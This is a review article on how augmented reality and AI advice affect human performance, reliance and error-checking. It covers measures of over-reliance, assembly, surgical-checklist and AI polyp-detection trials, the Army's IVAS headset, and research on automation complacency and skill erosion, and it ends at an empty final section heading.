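# How augmented reality and AI assistance change human performance, trust and error-checking

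## Augmented reality, AI advice and how reliance is measured

Augmented reality (AR) places computer-generated images or text in a person's view of the physical world. A mechanic looking at an engine through an AR headset still sees the engine, but also sees an arrow on the bolt to loosen. Virtual reality replaces the view of the physical world. AR equipment for work is usually a head-worn display, such as glasses, a visor or a headset.

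In early AR systems, people decided in advance where to place arrows. AI systems now make more of those decisions in real time from camera images, and some of the decisions are wrong. Most research on whether users notice such errors has used ordinary screens, and AR research has adopted much of its vocabulary and many of its methods.

### From the aircraft factory to the delivery round

The computer scientist Ivan Sutherland built the first see-through head-worn display in 1968, using half-silvered mirrors and a sensor that tracked the head. The term "augmented reality" came later from Boeing, where Caudell and Mizell's 1992 paper *Augmented Reality* proposed a headset for people who assemble aircraft by hand. Many airliner parts were made in lots of fewer than ten, too few to repay the cost of programming a robot. Workers instead followed templates, paper drawings and annotated plywood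 boards, which had to be changed whenever the engineering design changed. A headset that drew directly on the design files would remove the need for them. Caudell told Popular Science that he thought of "augmenting" the worker's reality after a meeting about the wiring boards.

The demonstration system combined a commercial one-eye display with a magnetic sensor that measured head position up to fifty times a second. An ordinary PC drew the graphics. For wiring work, the wearer saw a red line on a blank pegboard marking the path of each wire in turn. For connectors, where a worker might have to match fifty wires to their pins from a paper chart, a red line stuck out of the hole for the current wire. The picture covered only about seven degrees to either side, which Caudell and Mizell compared to looking through a cardboard tube, and it lagged behind head movements. MIT Technology Review's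 *Virtual Assembly* describes a later Boeing version with a computer worn at the waist, a visor over one eye and a camera that found reference marks on the workpiece, so that the computer could realign the image whenever the head moved.

The hardware has since shrunk to roughly the size of a pair of glasses. Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) lists a weight of about 135 grams, a 51-degree field of view and a seven-millisecond delay between a movement and the matching change in the image. Popa's *Snap launches its AR glasses at $2,195 as a consumer product* (2026) reports that the glasses cost $2,195 and use AI from OpenAI and Google.

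Amazon's smart glasses for delivery drivers are a current workplace example. The display, which combines cameras with AI sensing, was still in development when Fortune (2025) reported on it. Amazon says the glasses switch on once the driver has parked, show which packages to take from the van, give turn-by-turn walking directions to the door and warn of hazards on the way. The company expects later versions to detect when a driver has left a package at the wrong address. Garland (2026) reported in *Amazon deploys thousands of smart glasses to delivery drivers* that hundreds of drivers have used the glasses and that Amazon plans to deploy 5,000 pairs in 2026 and more in 2027.

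In Boeing's 1992 system, the arrow took its position from an engineering file, so it was correct if the file was right and the headset sat properly. A newer system that interprets a camera image, or writes an instruction with a language model, can place a steady and perfectly aligned arrow on the wrong object.

### Content fixed to the world and content fixed to the display

Caudell and Mizell illustrated AR with a bright green arrow marking where to drill a hole inside a fuselage. The arrow is fixed to the world, meaning it stays on that spot as the wearer moves around. The system does this by tracking where the wearer's head is and which way it points, then redrawing the arrow for each new viewpoint.

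Content fixed to the display, such as a small map in the corner, stays in the same part of the view wherever the wearer looks. The system doesn't need to track the direction of the wearer's head to keep it there. Amazon says only that its walking directions appear in the driver's field of view, so they may or may not be fixed to the display.

An overlay is world-fixed content drawn on top of the object or place it refers to. World-fixed content can also sit to one side, like a panel of text floating beside a machine. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) call overlays "embedded" and use "situated" for information that shares the physical space but does not lie on its object. They compared an embedded X-ray view through walls with a situated small, flat map.

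A map shows the building from above, so the wearer has to turn "north of the stairs" into "behind me and to the left", which takes effort, particularly in a hurry. An overlay removes that step, but it may also remove a chance to notice that the advice makes no sense.

They also fail differently. A world-fixed arrow can mark the wrong hole because the instruction was wrong or because the headset slipped and the image drifted. Both errors look the same to the wearer. Caudell and Mizell wrote that even the lightest headset would eventually move on the wearer's face, and they proposed quick alignment checks for the factory floor.

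### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is a person's belief or feeling about how dependable a system is, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person accepts or rejects the system's advice. The two can easily differ. A worker may have to use a system they doubt, while someone else may trust a system chiefly because it tends to agree with them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that feelings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI at the right moments.

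Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice and choosing something worse. Appropriate reliance requires both accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, so it is not a midpoint between high and low reliance. A person who accepts all the advice of a system that is right 95 per cent of the time will score 95 per cent without distinguishing good advice from bad.

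Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without adequately examining the evidence behind it. It is one of several causes of over-reliance, since a person can also examine the evidence carefully and still accept a wrong recommendation.

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose an inspector working alone finds 70 of every 100 faults, the AI alone finds 85, and the inspector using the AI finds 80. This is augmentation without synergy, because the inspector has improved but the AI alone would have found five more faults. Many papers call synergy "complementary performance", and Liu and colleagues note that experiments rarely find it.

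### Counting acceptances and overrides

To count cases of over-reliance, an experimenter needs advice that is sometimes wrong and must know exactly when it is wrong. The surest way to do this is to plant the errors. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, in effect a script. Liu and colleagues did the same in AR, with a script that suggested the best of four options in five of eight trials and a worse one in the other three. In Rejc's *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (2026), the errors came from a language-model assistant inside an AR system, and eye tracking recorded where the wearers looked while they dealt with the errors.

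The simplest way to score reliance is to report the percentage of right advice people followed and the percentage of wrong advice they ignored. But as *Explain To Decide* (2023) explains, an answer may match the advice only by coincidence, because the person might have given it anyway. Even someone guessing at random among four options would "accept" a quarter of all wrong suggestions.

Most experimenters deal with the coincidence problem by asking for two answers. The person (the "judge") first decides alone, then sees the advice of the "advisor" and may revise. This judge-advisor arrangement comes from research on advice between humans, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments used some version of it. Experimenters can then calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of decisions initially at odds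 with the advice that the person changed to agree with it. For numerical estimates, the equivalent is the weight of advice, which measures how far the person moved toward the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5.

A high switch fraction can be good or bad, depending on whether the person or the AI was right. Finer measures therefore include only cases where exactly one of them was right at the start.

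| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two ratios that measure reliance. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of cases in which the person switches to the AI's advice, among those where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the proportion of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, among those where the person was initially right and the advice was wrong. For example, a hypothetical participant who adopts the right advice in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps the right answer in 4 of 10 cases of the second scores 0.75 and 0.4. This participant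 benefits from the AI's good advice but often gives up right answers when the advice is wrong, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

These ratios omit cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start. An older scoring method counts these cases as over-reliance if the person keeps the wrong answer. Two laboratories could therefore observe the same behaviour and report different amounts of over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used the ratios, ten used the older method and two used another scheme.

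The two-answer method also suits AR poorly. An arrow on a drill hole is visible as soon as the worker looks, so asking for an unaided answer first adds a pause for thought that the real job doesn't have. The alternative is to show the advice with the task and compare the results with trials without advice, as only four of the 22 experiments did. This is closer to real use, but researchers cannot tell which individual answers the advice changed. Twenty of the 22 experiments also tested novices, so the measures are less well established for skilled workers.

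### When a person with AI beats the AI

For a task with one right answer, where the person sees the advice and then accepts or rejects it, a short formula connects reliance to results:

team accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b) × h

Here r is the AI's accuracy, a is the rate at which the person accepts right advice, b is the rate at which they accept wrong advice, and h is their accuracy after rejecting wrong advice. The team gets the right answer if the AI is right and the person accepts its advice, or if the AI is wrong and the person rejects its advice and then finds the right answer unaided. Only one answer is right, so rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong answer.

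As a hypothetical example, let r = 0.8, a = 0.9, b = 0.6 and h = 0.7. In 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 800, and the person accepts its advice in 720 of those. In the 200 cases where the AI is wrong, the person accepts its advice in 120 and rejects it in 80, then gets 56 of those 80 right. The person is therefore right in 776 cases, an accuracy of 0.776, compared with 0.8 for the AI alone. If the person would score 0.75 without AI, this is augmentation without synergy.

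If the person catches more of the AI's errors, so that b falls to 0.3 and nothing else changes, they reject 140 pieces of wrong advice and get 98 of those cases right. Team accuracy rises to 0.818, which is higher than the AI's accuracy alone.

The break-even point lies between the two, at a b of about 0.43. By rejecting right advice, the person loses the team 80 cases in 1,000, so they have to correct more than 80 of the AI's 200 errors for the team to do better than the AI alone. If b is above the break-even point, the person in this example would do better to accept all the advice and match the AI's accuracy of 0.8.

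The gap between a and b therefore matters more than the general level of acceptance. Anything that only makes people more trusting is likely to raise both rates, and if the person accepts all advice, the team performs just as the AI would alone. Synergy also becomes harder to achieve as AI improves. With r = 0.95 and a still at 0.9, the person loses 95 right answers in 1,000 and can recover at most 35 from the AI's 50 errors, even by catching every one. Synergy would then require the person to accept more than 96 per cent of the AI's right advice and still catch nearly all of its mistakes.

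The value of h is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong. Those cases may be hard for everyone, which would make h lower than the person's usual accuracy. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, and it covers only decisions for which the AI gives advice, so it doesn't count a hazard that the wearer misses while following an arrow.

Much of the disagreement about assistance is over how working with guidance every day changes these quantities and what the formula leaves out. One view is that assistance makes people better at their work by giving them the right information where and when they need it. Another is that it weakens attention and skill, so people look less at what the display doesn't mark and gradually lose the ability to catch its mistakes. A third is that people and machines should divide decisions between them, each taking the cases they handle better,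 instead of having a person review every piece of advice. A fourth is that design determines the outcome, so the same person and AI may do well or badly together depending on how and when the advice appears and what the person has to do before accepting it.

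## The view that assistance makes people better at their work

A mechanic who works from a manual has to look away from the engine, find the right page, remember the step while turning back, and work out how a flat drawing matches the part in front of them. Supporters of assistance point out that the mechanic can make a mistake at any of these points, none of which is part of the repair itself. Guidance shown on the engine removes most of this extra work. Guidance from an AI system may also include something the mechanic doesn't know, such as what an unusual fault looks like.

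### Why guidance in place should help

At Boeing, Caudell and Mizell expected their headset to save money and prevent errors, including in jobs too complex to show with an arrow. Some aircraft parts can be removed only by twisting and turning them around the surrounding tubing in a particular sequence, so Caudell and Mizell proposed drawing a wire-frame copy over the part and animating its path out.

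Tang (2001), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Augmented Reality in Object Assembly*, divided the expected benefits of AR into effects that an experiment could test. Pictures in front of the eyes should reduce head and eye movement, as head-up displays had done for pilots. Pictures attached to the workpiece should also spare the wearer from switching attention between instructions and task, and from mentally rotating a drawing to match their viewpoint. Tang expected AR to help with learning too, because people remember things better when they associate them with places. One of his examples was the Greek orator Demosthenes, who memorised long speeches by imagining a walk through his house and attaching each part to a different spot.

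Boeing's headset would have shown workers known information where they needed it. AI can also help when the answer isn't known in advance. For example, nobody knows before a colonoscopy where the polyps are, but software can predict their locations during the procedure. These predictions can help experts as well as beginners, provided they include polyps that the expert would miss, but they can also be wrong.

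### Assembly and maintenance

*Comparative effectiveness of augmented reality in object assembly* (Tang, Owen and colleagues, 2003) reports an early controlled test. The details here come from Tang's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment. Seventy-five students with no experience of AR built a Duplo model in 56 steps. At each step they had to find a brick of the right colour and size in an unsorted bin and place it in the right position and direction. All followed wordless pictures. One group used a printed manual and another a monitor. A third saw the pictures on a see-through headset, like a screen floating in front of them, and the fourth saw each brick drawn in three dimensions at its place on the model.

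| Instructions | Average time (seconds) | Errors linked to an earlier mistake | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed manual | 864 | 7.21 | 2.16 |
| Monitor | 686 | 6.17 | 2.28 |
| Headset, floating screen | 668 | 7.11 | 2.39 |
| Headset, overlay | 651 | 0.21 | 1.42 |

The overlay group made 1.63 errors each on average, against 8.44 to 9.50 in the other groups. Tang and colleagues put the reduction at 82 per cent and also measured lower mental effort. The most informative comparison is with the floating-screen group, whose members also had the instructions in front of their eyes but made as many errors as the people with paper. So looking away can't have been the main cause of errors in this task, and the overlay helped by showing each brick where it belonged.

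Most of the improvement was a drop in errors linked to an earlier mistake. Someone following a picture who puts one brick too far to the left will probably position the next brick relative to it, whereas an overlay marks the correct spot wherever the last brick went. Other errors fell by only about a third. The 82 per cent figure therefore depends on a task in which mistakes build on each other, and AR would probably prevent fewer errors in a job made up of separate steps.

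The overlay group finished 25 per cent faster than the paper group but only 5 per cent faster than the monitor group. The gap between overlay and monitor was 35 seconds, which is small beside the variation between individuals. Most of the saving over paper came from having the pictures on a screen and changing them by voice. Comparing AR only with paper would have made this saving look like an effect of AR.

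Tang also had every participant wear the headset, including those using the manual, so its weight, dimmed view and narrow field of vision could not explain the differences between groups. But this design does not show whether a worker with an overlay does better than one with a good screen and no headset, which is the choice an employer faces.

Later research generally supports the claim that AR can help, but the reported benefits vary widely. *A Survey on Extended Reality Technologies*, a systematic review of 95 maintenance studies from 2014 to 2025, lists a 38 per cent cut in completion time and a 92.4 per cent cut in errors among the demonstrated benefits. These figures are better read as what AR can achieve than as what a typical workshop should expect. *The Impact of Augmented Reality Devices on Operator Performance in Manufacturing Contexts* (Belsito, Franciosi and Di Pasquale, 2024),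 an analysis of published cases, found that completion times fell with some types of AR device, including projectors and monitors, but not with all.

Many of the individual trials are small and use beginners. In *Real-time Noise-Resilient Augmented Reality for Sustainable Industrial Maintenance in Industry 5.0*, 20 people with no mechanical experience replaced the seal on a water pump. AR cut their time by 30 per cent and their errors by about half. A trial of this size gives only a rough estimate, and beginners have the most to gain from guidance that an experienced technician may not need.

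Supporters reasonably reply to the point about beginners that experts are often new to the particular job in front of them. Tang noted that even expert assemblers consult the manual for complicated or rare procedures, and that factories making small, customised batches keep changing the procedure. Boeing, which worked in small lots, was in this position.

### Crisis checklists in the operating room

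Cardiac arrest during surgery is another task that skilled people rarely face. Hospitals have checklists for such crises, but a paper booklet is awkward to use in the middle of one. In *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence*, a trial published in 2025, Harari, Altaweel and colleagues tested whether showing the checklist in a headset would help. They argue that showing clinicians urgent information in their field of view may make decisions faster and more precise.

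The trial used 24 teams, each with an anaesthesiologist and a nurse from one of two teaching hospitals, plus stand-ins for the surgical staff. Each team spent about three and a half hours in a simulated operating room, handling crises such as a stopped heart or an air bubble in the bloodstream. They worked with a checklist displayed in a Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset, with a paper booklet kept near the anaesthesia machine and the nurse's station, or with no checklist. Two physicians watched the recordings and marked whether the team had carried out each critical step.

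Teams missed 29.81 per cent of the steps with no checklist, 18.32 per cent with a paper checklist and 15.1 per cent with an AR one. (The abstract misprints the figure for paper as 8.32.) Having a checklist therefore cut the share of missed steps by 11.5 percentage points, and moving it into the headset cut it by another 3.2. The physicians scored 595 steps in total. If these were spread evenly over the three conditions, the 24 teams together missed about six fewer steps with AR than with paper.

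Harari and colleagues warn that AR's small advantage over paper could be due to chance, and that teams may have improved as they got used to the simulation. The difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.048), and when the researchers analysed the four types of crisis separately, it was significant in only two. The two physicians who scored the videos belonged to the research team and could presumably see who was wearing a headset. The evidence that having a checklist helps is much stronger, because the benefit was large and appeared with both paper and AR.

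The headset may also have increased anaesthesiologists' mental load. A heart-rhythm measure used as a sign of this load was higher when they used AR than in the other two conditions. Harari and colleagues first took this to mean that the headset was a burden, but they note that it could equally reflect closer attention to the patient. Among nurses, the measure was highest with no checklist.

The instructions for both the Duplo model and the checklists were always right, so r in the formula for team accuracy was 1. The best strategy was to accept everything, and the experiments could not measure b, the rate at which people accept wrong advice. Both experiments measured people either with the guidance or in a separate condition without it. Neither took the guidance away afterwards to see what people had learned, so Tang's idea that AR helps people remember remained untested.

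### Polyp detection in veterans' hospitals

Colonoscopy is a test of this view in which the AI makes mistakes and the doctors already know the job. The doctor examines the bowel through a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor watches a screen instead of wearing a headset, but the box appears around the suspicious spot, much as an AR overlay would.

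The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer afterwards. Controlled trials had shown that the software raises detection, but studies of everyday practice had generally not found a benefit.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee et al., 2026) reports a test of computer-aided detection in everyday practice. The US Veterans Health Administration installed the devices at 42 randomly selected facilities and left 97 others without them. The researchers compared more than 334,000 colonoscopies from before and after the installation. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8 to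 51.1 per cent at the others.

After adjusting for other differences, Dominitz and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 22 per cent higher where the device was available. Odds are the chance of finding an adenoma divided by the chance of not finding one, so the detection rate itself was less than 22 per cent higher. Starting from 50.7 per cent, the difference means finding adenomas in about five more patients in every hundred.

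When the researchers divided the doctors into five groups by their earlier detection rates, all five improved by similar amounts. Dominitz had expected weaker doctors to gain the most, according to an interview in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Even doctors who had started above 65 per cent found more. Of those who had started below 40 per cent, 55 per cent reached that benchmark at facilities with the AI tool, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. These results are strong evidence that assistance is useful to more than just beginners, at least for a task in which anyone can overlook something on a moving image.

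Many of the doctors didn't notice the benefit. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports that 40 per cent of those surveyed saw no effect on their own detection rate, while 46 per cent thought it had improved slightly. Half complained of too many false alarms.

The study gives some indirect evidence about how doctors checked the AI's output. Doctors at the equipped facilities did not remove more harmless tissue, which suggests that they were rejecting most of the false alarms. They also took about as long as before to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. But the AI can also fail to flag a polyp, and hospital records contain little information about those cases because a polyp that both the software and the doctor miss is not recorded at the time. A doctor might search the unmarked parts of the image less carefully and still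 have a higher detection rate overall.

The study also could not show whether patients lived longer as a result. The records did not include the size of the polyps, and the additional ones may have been mostly small and slow-growing. The device made no significant difference to the number of cancers found during the examination. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes a more encouraging analysis of US health records, which linked AI-assisted colonoscopy to nearly half the earlier rate of interval cancer, meaning cancer that appears between one colonoscopy and the next. However, the analysis compared AI-assisted procedures with earlier practice and did not assign the technology at random, so other improvements in care could account for some of the difference.

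The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities. Dominitz raised the possibility that trainees will learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps and that experienced doctors will get worse at working alone, an effect his study did not measure. He compared the software to blind-spot indicators in cars, which drivers may come to depend on but which may also prevent accidents. People who hold this view think the results with the device are what matter, as long as the device is always available and working.

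### Soldiers with the IVAS headset

The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset built by Microsoft, was a much more ambitious attempt to help skilled people. It combined night vision and heat sensors with a compass, a map of other soldiers' positions and the view through the wearer's rifle sight. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it and expected them to move, shoot and keep track of events better.

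*Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes a field test of the IVAS 1.0 headset in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with the equipment it already used. Soldiers also fired live ammunition with each set of equipment on three ranges, by day and by night.

The company was more successful with the equipment it already had than with IVAS. On the range where soldiers worked in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain, nausea or tunnel vision. They also complained that the headset was cumbersome and unreliable, worked poorly in low light, restricted their side vision and made it hard to tell friend from foe.

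Supporters of AR can fairly say that these are mostly faults of one headset, and three missions are too few to measure the size of the disadvantage. But the case for guidance in place assumes that the display helps the wearer more than it hinders them. Everyone in Tang's experiment wore a headset, so its comparison left out the drawbacks of wearing one, whereas the Army's test included them in full. The soldiers also compared IVAS with night-vision goggles they knew well, which are harder to beat than a paper booklet.

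The Army bought the headsets anyway. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal spending for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the programme produced almost 10,000 units of versions 1.0 and 1.1, all now obsolete and in storage. GAO found that the Army had started production with little evidence from realistic tests and had never run such a test on version 1.1. According to DOT&E's later report on IVAS, the Army cancelled the April 2025 field assessment of a redesigned version 1.2 and does not intend to test, produce or field any version in future.

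GAO concluded that version 1.2 did not adequately fix the earlier problems with low light and weight. An Army spokesperson, however, told Task & Purpose that the new version had improved low-light performance and reliability enough but was "unaffordable to produce at scale".

The replacement programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, has two contractors. Anduril, which took over the IVAS contract from Microsoft, has developed another headset. The start-up Rivet chose toughened smart glasses instead and has delivered 70 prototypes to the Army, according to *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026). Rivet designed the glasses to help infantry with targeting and navigation, but now also intends them for technical and mechanical work.

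## The view that assistance weakens attention and skill

Dominitz's worry that trainees will learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps is a recent form of an older argument from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The argument developed as computers took over much of the running of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Researchers who make it generally accept that assistance usually improves results, but they worry about how years of assistance affect the person and about what happens when the assistance is wrong or missing.

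### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic statement of this view, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that engineers automate a plant because they see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and want to remove the operator from the system. But engineers can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

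Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. Something is probably wrong with the plant when they take over, so they need to be more skilled than usual.

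Diagnosing a fault raises the same problem. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge described a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled plants manually would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which someone who has to take over suddenly can't do.

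Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also install computers because they make better decisions than operators, then give the operators what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", judging whether the computers' decisions are right.

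Operators of a plant with frequent alarms get regular practice. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely need to step in.

Most of this concerns operators with little to do, whereas a mechanic following AR arrows still turns the bolts but may stop practising how to work out which bolt to turn. Bainbridge briefly discussed this kind of assistance. She noted that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking. She also wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they could take in the information without thinking.

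*Ironies of Automation* combines findings about memory and practice with a few studies of control rooms and cockpits, and reports no new experiment. It therefore gives good reasons to expect a loss of skill but no estimate of its size.

### Where attention goes

Bainbridge's operators miss failures because nothing is happening, but many people who use AI advice have several things to attend to at once. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on such situations, covering complacency, the tendency to monitor an automatic system too little and so miss its failures, and automation bias. Researchers had usually treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by where people direct their attention.

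Complacency appeared when people had several tasks and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. People attend to the tasks that will go wrong without them and leave the automated one alone. If nothing goes wrong, they have a reason to check even less next time. Noticing a failure would make them more careful, but the less they check, the fewer failures they notice. On this account, complacency is a habit that a sensible person can learn from experience. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners.

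Because of automation bias, a person may fail to act when the system doesn't alert them, or may act on wrong advice. Looking at the evidence does not always prevent the second error, since people can look without taking in what they see, like the operators who copied down numbers for the log.

The same reasoning explains why the remaining failures of a very reliable system can be hard to catch. Users have seen few or no failures, so they have little reason to look for one. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, note that people are more likely to follow automation into an error when the automation is more reliable, although not every study has found this.

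Greater reliability can still improve results overall. If a system improves from 80 to 95 per cent accuracy, its users may become less careful and accept 60 per cent of its wrong advice instead of 30 per cent. In 1,000 cases, they would then accept 30 of its 50 errors, where before they accepted 60 of 200. Half as many errors get through, although users are twice as likely to accept each one. The overall result is better if all errors are about equally serious, but worse if the few that remain are much more serious than those the improvement removed.

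### The lumberjack trade-off

An aid can also vary in how much of the work it does. Slides from NASA illustrate this with a device that helps pilots avoid collisions. A simple version displays all nearby aircraft, and a more selective one displays only those most likely to be a threat. A third suggests manoeuvres, such as climbing or turning left. The most automated version chooses the manoeuvre and tells the pilot to climb. Researchers call this scale the degree of automation.

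According to the "lumberjack" hypothesis, a higher degree of automation improves results while the aid works and worsens them when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Under the hypothesis, a more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate but do more harm when it fails.

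The group had tested the hypothesis in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the aid from least to most automated and calculated how closely this order matched the order of the results. The correlation runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no consistent relationship. One of the results they examined was situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is happening in the system and around it.

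| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by users | 12 | −0.24 |

All four results are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the benefit is better established than the costs. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that people did worse after using more automation. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no difference and two found an improvement. The correlations also show only how consistent the pattern was, so a correlation of −0.34 could go with a small drop in performance or a disastrous one.

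Performance dropped most consistently after a breakdown when an aid went beyond helping people understand the situation and began choosing the action for them. Across the experiments that included this shift, the correlation was −0.90, but only two of them seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. If the pattern is real, it matters for AR because some AR cues, such as an arrow on a bolt, indicate what to do, while others, such as a label showing a pipe's temperature, leave the decision to the mechanic.

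The experiments also provide more evidence about losing an aid than about being misled by one. A mechanic whose headset goes blank knows that it has failed, but one who sees an arrow on the wrong bolt may not. The meta-analysis measured performance only after complete breakdowns. It counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness and combined it with other measures, such as questionnaires.

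Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the hypothesis with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators used either manual procedures or one of three versions of a computerised procedure system. Operators with more automation handled failures no worse and had better situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

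Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a fair test. The failure was a plant valve that didn't close. The procedure system kept working, and a working aid should help people deal with a broken valve. In the situation awareness test, operators said which measurements were important, not what their current values were. The study did not measure routine performance, and it may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators also reported feeling more cut off from the process at higher degrees of automation.

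The objection about the valve is the most damaging, because the hypothesis concerns failures of the aid itself. But the objection does not supply the missing evidence from skilled workers, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such evidence could ever support general predictions, because they consider complex systems different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. If they are right, that is a reason to test each AR system in the job an employer wants to use it for.

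### The accountants who lost their software

Laboratory experiments last hours or days, too short for much skill to fade. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a case that lasted years. A Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees had used a specialised program to track fixed assets, such as machinery, until it dropped the program in 2015.

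Accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years in which a business uses it. In Finland, the amount in the company's accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return, and accountants must track the difference from year to year. A mistake can build up unnoticed and be very hard to trace later. The program calculated both amounts, produced completed tax forms and anticipated questions from the tax office.

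The accountants had good reasons to trust the program. Neither the auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports, and its maker kept it up to date with the law and answered questions. The program included a guide explaining the logic of its calculations, but the accountants hardly ever opened it. They attended seminars on changes in tax law but learned little because they expected the program to handle them.

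The company then replaced this program and its general accounting system with a single new system, in which accountants had to do most of the fixed-asset work by hand. When asked what the new system should include, the accountants couldn't give a full answer because they didn't know everything the old one did. One of the old system's functions allocated certain differences between the two sets of figures. Someone involved in the change thought this function was a luxury and left it out. The accountants discovered the omission when the balance sheet didn't add up, by which time nobody had made the allocations for two years.

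They had to relearn the work. They read the regulations, copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and checked their own calculations against its past results. They worked through problems together and wrote manuals for one another. The company sent them on courses and, for the hardest cases, paid the old program's maker for advice. One accountant, who had mostly done general accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change.

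Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, returned to the company and described what had happened as a loop. Relying on the program made people less attentive to what it was doing, to their own competence and to whether its output was correct. Their skills declined as a result, which made them more reliant on the program. Nobody noticed while it was working. (The two papers disagree on how long that was: the first gives more than a decade and the second seven years.)

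The case shows how a loss of skill can stay hidden, but it is weaker evidence of how much skill people lost. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, and the 2018 paper relies on three people who had used both systems, two accountants and their manager. One of the accountants had never done the work by hand, so she had never learned the skill, rather than losing it. Even fully skilled staff would have had some of the trouble, because the new system did less of the work. The old program was also reliable, so the case provides little evidence of whether the accountants would have caught its mistakes.

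### Replies to the argument

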